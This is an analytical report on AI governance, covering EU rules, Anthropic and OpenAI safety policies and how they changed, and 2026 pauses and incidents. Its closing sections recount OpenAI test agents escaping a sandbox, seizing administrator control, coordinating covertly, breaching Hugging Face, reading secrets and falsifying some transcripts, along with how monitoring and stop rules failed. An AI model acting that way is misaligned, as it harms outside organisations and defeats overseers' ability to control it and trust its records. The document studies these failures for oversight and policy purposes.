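A company may skip outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The second is when the company searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

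After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

All these experts test the model. The chapter doesn't require an outside compliance audit, though a company may use outside auditors as part of its internal checks.

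### Deadlines for serious incidents

Unless circumstances are exceptional, a company must send its first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident. It must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
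- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

California generally allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York 72 hours. The first European report must state what the company has done or plans to do in response, so it would mention a shutdown. The company must then report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that.

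### A model that exceeds its tier

In this invented example, a provider's framework places a model in the third tier for cyberattacks if it completes at least 20 of a fixed set of 40 hacking tasks. Only vetted customers may use models in that tier or above. The provider released a model that had completed 11 tasks. On Monday 7 June 2027, an outside evaluator tells the provider that the same model completes 23 when connected to a new tool.

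The risk may still be acceptable when a model reaches the third tier. If the provider already admitted only vetted customers, it might reasonably keep selling the model while it updated the Model Report. Here the model is open to everyone, so the required protection is missing and the provider must act under Measure 4.2. It could cut off unvetted customers or withdraw the model.

Suppose the provider cuts them off on 9 June. Waiting another week would not clearly have breached the chapter, because no clause specifies how quickly the provider must act. It is also unclear whether the vetted customers may keep using the model during the reassessment. The rule against proceeding suggests they must stop, but the option of restricting a model instead of withdrawing it suggests they may continue.

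New tests with outside evaluators begin on 14 June and end 20 business days later, on 9 July. The provider approves an updated Model Report on 13 July and must give it to the AI Office by 20 July. The Office might therefore receive its first official notice of the problem six weeks after the provider learned of it. The chapter requires only that the provider finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". The evaluators could normally publish their findings by 19 July, a day before the Office's copy is due.

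The provider would have to give notice sooner after an actual attack. If it learned on 21 June that a customer had used the model in a serious breach of a bank's network, its first report would be due by 26 June.

The provider might instead try to move the threshold by approving a new framework on 8 June that starts the third tier at 25 tasks. The chapter does not expressly forbid this, but the provider would have to explain the change in the changelog, justify the new tier as safe, and give the AI Office the unredacted text by 15 June. Disclosure would therefore come much sooner than under SB 53's 30-day rule, and would go to an authority that can act on it.

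### The Commission's powers and their first use

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's market access, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among the Commission's powers. A European regulator can therefore force a company to stop offering a model, a power that neither SB 53 nor New York's law expressly gives a regulator.

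The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, while the Californian maximum is $1 million per violation. Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

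The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself under Article 92.

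Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reported that the AI Office had questioned both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware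 of an incident helps little in such cases. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

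Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research activities, and the break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested that the break-ins could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports that reading, since it covers development before release and both companies signed it. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so the question remains open.

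### Too heavy, or too trusting

Critics in industry find the European rules too burdensome. xAI objected to the other two chapters, but the safety chapter also takes a lot of work because it requires outside tests, a detailed report on each model and regular updates. The independent experts who chaired the drafting responded to the general concern about burden in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, saying they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. Smaller companies may also submit less detailed reports.

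The chairs did accept part of the criticism. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. The burden seems reasonable for a company like OpenAI or Google, but much harder to justify for a small developer whose model is well behind the leading ones.

Safety groups have the opposite complaint. Uuk describes an open letter from the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

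Defenders of the code can answer that a company has to justify its tiers to a regulator that sees the full text and may run its own tests on the model. That is a better safeguard than California's, but it depends on the regulator having enough skilled staff to test models and recognise when a measurable tier is set too high. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

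## Company policies in 2025 and 2026: what they now say about stopping and amending

The American laws and the European code leave each company to write its own conditions for stopping. Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote theirs in 2025 and 2026, as their models approached the danger levels described in the earlier versions. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause when safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI kept a promise to halt development of its most dangerous models, but reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

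### What each company would stop

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) required specific safeguards once a model passed a capability threshold. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately, it would take interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was ready. This was firmer than the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic expected not to need withdrawal in most cases.

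Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to a delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it has one. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
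- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

In a third situation, where a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could feasibly copy, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

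The list omits the most likely situation in a close race, where a competitor with weak protections is only slightly behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the list does not cover. Neither promise covers a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, unless the model can also automate research. For that danger, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

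OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, reduced the four ratings of 2023 to two, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, it will "halt further development". In 2023 OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model still rated above medium after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that change and that OpenAI would now handle political persuasion through its terms of service and monitoring for violations.

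Three other large developers set different conditions in their 2025 policies. Meta's February framework called for stopping development of a model that reached the "critical" risk level and withholding one that reached "high". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September, allowed general release only after an internal body approved a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. xAI's August framework dealt with a system already in use.

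| Policy | Condition | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | A model has passed a threshold, and neither the required safeguards nor interim measures are adequate | The model's use, and training of models as capable |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic is clearly ahead and cannot show that risk is contained, or its protections are weaker than those of equally capable and careful rivals | Development and release, for as long as needed |
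| OpenAI (April 2025) | Critical capability, with no standard yet for adequate safeguards | Further development |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | A model has reached a critical level without an approved safety case | General release |
| Meta (February 2025) | "Critical" or "high" risk | Development at "critical", release at "high" |
| xAI (August 2025) | Letting a system run would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of catastrophe | The running system, temporarily |

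xAI's condition is the closest of these to an emergency stop, but it contains no measurement, so an outsider could hardly tell when xAI should have acted. Anthropic's version 3.4 has no clause on withdrawing a released model, and it doesn't name anyone who could switch a model off at night.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 comparison that gave Meta 50 percent for its commitment to halt development, counted the lack of capability thresholds for pausing development among the most serious and widespread gaps in the industry. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also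 covered twelve companies and treated halting deployment and halting development as separate elements, but it describes the policies without scoring them. Both studies predate Anthropic's rewrite.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic previously committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the summary in its policy's record of changes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that pledge with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

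The lists differ greatly for the most capable models. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and publish the results. The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, but the new one allows it to continue if it carries out its whole plan and finds that the protections still fall short of its recommendation.

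Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while others keep developing AI with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the new version: tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not achieve some of the security needed at higher levels alone.

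*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic insider, says that the move away from hard commitments will probably upset some people. It responds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions explicitly warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

That is true, but it also weakens the case for the rewrite. The old policy already had an exception for the situation Anthropic feared, and Anthropic concedes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the general rule and used the exception when needed, explaining publicly which competitor had made a pause pointless. Instead it removed the rule before the situation arose. This shifted the burden of proof from the company, which had to justify going ahead, to its critics, who now have to show why it should stop.

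*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It valued the new public reports but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

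Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, was harsher. In a list of complaints about the company, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Calvin wrote that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when a company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos. Those choices are evidence of how Anthropic has behaved, but they don't restore the promise, which mattered because it was supposed to hold even if the company's leaders or finances changed.

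Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. By then, more than 1,000 people had signed a statement the Center for AI Safety had organised, criticising the risks Anthropic was taking.

At the end of that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that the industry should slow down. Amodei added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely. As a shutdown trigger, this lacks the elements an auditor would need, since it specifies no evidence, no deadline, and no decision-maker other than the company itself.

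Anthropic also adopted a far more exact rule. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one. An auditor with the company's logs could check when that use began, but the rule still needs to define when training ends, because developers often go on refining a model after the main run. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise such steps over time. Until it does, the company could drop the waiting period without the board vote and public notice that a change to its policy requires.

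### How one threshold moved

Nearly all of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches that threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, fitting two years of progress into one. The earlier rate is the fastest progress Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research. If the computing power for training triples in a normal year and better methods triple the value of each unit of computing, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so doubled progress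 would mean an 81-fold gain in a single year.

Anthropic changed this definition twice in the months after the rewrite. According to its public page on the policy, readers of version 3.0 could have taken the test to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that the test meant doubling the pace of improvement in AI itself. That is harder to meet, because researchers could produce twice as much without AI improving twice as fast.

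In July Anthropic addressed a further case, in which progress holds steady at 10 units a year but would have fallen to 5 without AI tools. AI would then account for half of the progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because total progress is not speeding up. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress might just continue at the same rate. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a company's AI could do most of its research without crossing the threshold, as long as other sources of progress were declining.

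Four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share-sale document, filed on 10 November, in which the company said it based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated 9 November about its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

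The policy is much less clear about what happens once the threshold is met. Meeting it doesn't itself require a pause. The first promise to delay covers a company that will "imminently" develop a highly capable model, so it could apply, but only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that it was well ahead. The second would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell which scenario it is in.

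Anthropic's duty to obtain a full outside review of a published risk report also depends on this definition. The duty applies if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important passages. If only future models have crossed the threshold, the duty may not yet apply to any report. In late November 2026, someone comparing Anthropic's conduct with its policy could tell that the company had declared the threshold met, but could not be sure which obligations had begun.

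The 2023 trigger for autonomy, with its fixed tasks and pass mark, was cruder but easier to check.

### How Anthropic amends its policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy largely keeps the 2023 amendment rule, under which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and no minimum notice period applies. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect.

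The record of changes is good. The change log in the July document covers all nine versions of the policy since 2023. Anthropic's web page on the policy, last updated in May 2026, links to the first eight and offers marked-up copies showing every altered word for several of the smaller revisions. It lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0, but that version was a complete rewrite, and a marked-up copy would have been hard to read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

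Those records show Anthropic repeatedly loosening a rule soon after struggling to meet it. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without first updating the policy, as one reading of the text required. The rules were specific enough for outsiders to understand exactly what had gone wrong. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months and stopped specifying tests in advance. It argued that the short deadline had pushed staff to test often at the expense of quality, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before training a model at the current one.

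The amendment of 14 May 2025 came even closer to the event it affected, making Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard easier to meet eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. The standard had excused Anthropic only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended this to any sophisticated insider. The company explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. Unlike the invented chief executive who raised a threshold after a bad test result, Anthropic needed its board's approval and published the change before the release.

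Anthropic gave a similar warning two weeks before its February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, took effect. On 10 February it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A rewrite of that size must have taken longer than two weeks to prepare, so the report didn't cause it, but Anthropic gave the same difficulty as one of its reasons for the change.

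Some amendments have tightened the rules. In late April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. The July version required Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, every passage it removes from a public risk report, but it narrowed guaranteed access to the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The company cited its growth and the need to restrict some highly sensitive information.

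For changes in practice, Anthropic promises to keep to the protections described in its latest risk report or to report noteworthy departures, usually in the next one. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so if it weakened a protection a week after one report, the public might not learn of the change for almost half a year. The chemical-safety rule and the European code both require an assessment before each change, but Anthropic's policy calls only for "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. A more capable model used inside the company can trigger an earlier analysis, which Anthropic must publish within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, through automated research or misbehaviour, than the models it has already analysed publicly.

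Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has met or changed. In February 2026, for example, the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for defeating its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find flaws. It reported success on 6 October. Anthropic assessed its own work, but readers can compare the result with the original wording and deadline. The company's shutdown conditions would benefit from a similar public record.

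### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Trust. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear, which gives one employee considerable influence over how loose terms such as "significant lead" are read.

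However, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that other companies already create, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The company must also explain how its protections compare with its rivals', how far the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder for two executives to justify going ahead by citing a careless competitor.

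OpenAI largely kept its 2023 arrangement, so the person who applies the conditions for stopping can still approve changes to them unless the board intervenes. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year.

The framework gives much of the testing work to the Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed. A protocol that assigns duties to a named team should also state who takes them over when the company reorganises.

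### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework applies this to both High and Critical capabilities. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world and would limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

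To make an adjustment under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a system. It must judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

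According to Fortune, OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had released a similar one. The policy does allow this, but under conditions that Fortune leaves out. Outsiders could check some of these conditions. They could see whether OpenAI acknowledges an adjustment, and another laboratory could to some extent compare two companies' filters. The most important condition concerns overall risk, which OpenAI alone judges.

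The clause also has a weakness that rewording cannot fix. If two companies each promise to stay slightly more protective than the other's weakest release, neither has to drop to the lowest level of protection, but both can weaken their protections after a third company that made no promise does so. Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided this by refusing to lower a model's safety level just because another company's model was equally dangerous. By 2026 both companies had accepted competitors' behaviour as a reason to do less, and Anthropic required more people to approve such a decision.

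### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 was the first public test of how clear OpenAI's framework is. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The framework lists safeguards for that level, including protections against the model acting against its operators when OpenAI uses it widely within the company.

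The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those protections. It argued that the release broke the framework and therefore violated SB 53. That law, which took effect the month before, requires large developers to follow their published protocols.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. In its published safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra protections were meant only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction. Based on its tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked that ability. The company said it would clarify the text. Critics answered that the wording was clear and that the tests measured autonomy only indirectly.

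The text better supported the accusation, because the framework lists the protections as requirements at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI may still be right about what it intended and about what the model could do. If it meant something narrower, it could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons, as SB 53 requires for a material change. Instead, it explained its reading in the release document, so the public learned of the condition only when the company relied on it. A third party could not "readily ascertain" compliance with such a text, which is the standard in SB 1047.

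### The revision OpenAI announced in August 2026

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a much more capable model still in development. The company had reached that conclusion the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

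If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it sets the condition for restarting. *Path to Astra* set out the safeguards the company considered necessary against misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model. The halt could be short without breaking the rule.

By then OpenAI had said it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, gave two reasons: Astra's results, and a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The company said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported tighter limits on what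 research systems could access and do, and described OpenAI as rewriting its whole rulebook. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power the work required.

OpenAI had changed its practices and promised new text, but it had not yet amended the framework. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still cited the April 2025 version. The announcement does show that the framework's requirements for High models start too late. They begin with release or wide internal use, but the July attack happened during testing. To close that gap, a revision would have to state what stops a training run or an evaluation and who may stop it, which a general commitment to safeguards at every stage would not do.

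### Separate documents for the law

Since SB 53 took effect, both companies have kept their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the Californian law and the European code. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic states in its policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

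Keeping the two documents separate has practical advantages. California and the EU define serious harm differently, and a company can amend a technical policy more easily if it does not also serve as a legal filing. But SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable by requiring it to follow its "frontier AI framework", and a developer with two documents can choose which promises to put in that framework. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker legal framework alongside its main policy, and that the framework contained no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, but the description need not include a condition for stopping.

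A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy has weaker legal backing. California's Attorney General could still sue under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but the ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith. Such a case would therefore be much harder to prove than a company's failure to follow its framework.

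## The incidents and pauses of 2026: how stopping worked in practice

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped tests, training runs and whole models, sometimes within hours of an alert and sometimes weeks after the first warning. Only OpenAI's slowdown of work on Astra clearly followed from a condition the company had already published. Managers or duty staff improvised most of the other stops, and US export controls forced one.

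| Stopped (2026) | What stopped | Restarted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Two Anthropic models | 1 July | US export controls |
| 5 July | An internal OpenAI service that test agents had taken over | Service on 6 July, tests on 7 July | An outage and a security alert |
| 19 to 29 July | OpenAI's ExploitGym test, then a research model and its relatives | Case by case, under new limits | A security alert |
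| Summer, for two weeks | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | In stages; the largest planned run on 28 August | The July breach and early results on Astra |
| 7 August | Parts of Astra's development | In stages | A possible Critical rating |
| Summer (disclosed 31 August) | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some training environments | Training environments after several weeks | Safety and security concerns |
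| 20 September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Internal safety tests |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and switched off the filters it uses for customers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller part.

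Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

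OpenAI had seen signs of this behaviour weeks earlier. The company acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the first security incident in July did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered.

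On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and noticed that agents were using an internal service to pass messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The run continued until the volume of activity crashed the service late on 4 July. On 5 July responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the service on 26 June, the day before the tool detected the activity.

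Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The response to the June alert was the more serious failure, because staff had identified the source and let it continue. They apparently had little written guidance on when to stop. In late August OpenAI was still developing a list of model behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. In the scenario from *Deployment Corrections*, by contrast, the duty team's leader could check a plan for when to stop.

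The restart was also too quick. OpenAI took the damaged service offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. The company had fixed the technical faults it knew about, but it later admitted that it had not yet understood the wider problem with the agents' behaviour. A good restart condition would have required an explanation of that behaviour as well as a working service.

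### The stop on 19 July

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI stopped it. METR found that the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but its investigators did not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it did not know whose agent it was.

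Further activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered its security alert on 19 July. According to OpenAI's log, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and the first steps to stop the active tests came at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

The company has since adopted a much faster rule. Its monitoring system pages safety, security and research staff about the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If staff had received such a page at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have been expected to pause the agents by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

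The rule also requires staff to have a reason to let a run continue after an alert, and knowing which test caused the alert would not be enough. In June, they looked for a reason to stop the run and found none they thought sufficient.

It is less certain that the rule would have applied that day. It covers alerts from a system that reads a model's reasoning and actions, while the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional cybersecurity tool. The reasoning monitors were not running on the tests involved. OpenAI says the current version of its monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so its success on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

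Nearly all these details about the response come only from OpenAI. METR's team did not examine the company's own investigation or its planned repairs, and did not see the technical report before publication.

### Ten days to shut down one family of models

Stopping the ExploitGym test was much easier than stopping the model behind the attack. OpenAI had blocked new launches of the test by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself and of its derivatives. It then found another saved version from the same family that was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

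This is close to what SB 1047 meant by a full shutdown, and it took ten days from the first stop. An auditor who relied on the report of 23 July would have recorded the shutdown as complete six days too early. A developer can't promise to stop a model and its derivatives promptly without an up-to-date list of where every copy is running.

It also needs a way to reach them all. In its August report, OpenAI said it was developing a tool that would let responders halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. It was also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond. Both are useful improvements, but OpenAI was still building them after it had begun running very large numbers of capable agents at once.

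The records of such an incident may also be incomplete. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators therefore can't rely on the model's own transcript to establish when it misbehaved and whether staff responded in time. The developer should keep separate logs that the model cannot edit.

### Telling the people affected

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already referred the attack to law enforcement.

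OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public the next day. The nine-day gap between the start of the break-in and the warning resulted mostly from a failure of detection, which a shorter deadline for notifying victims would not have fixed.

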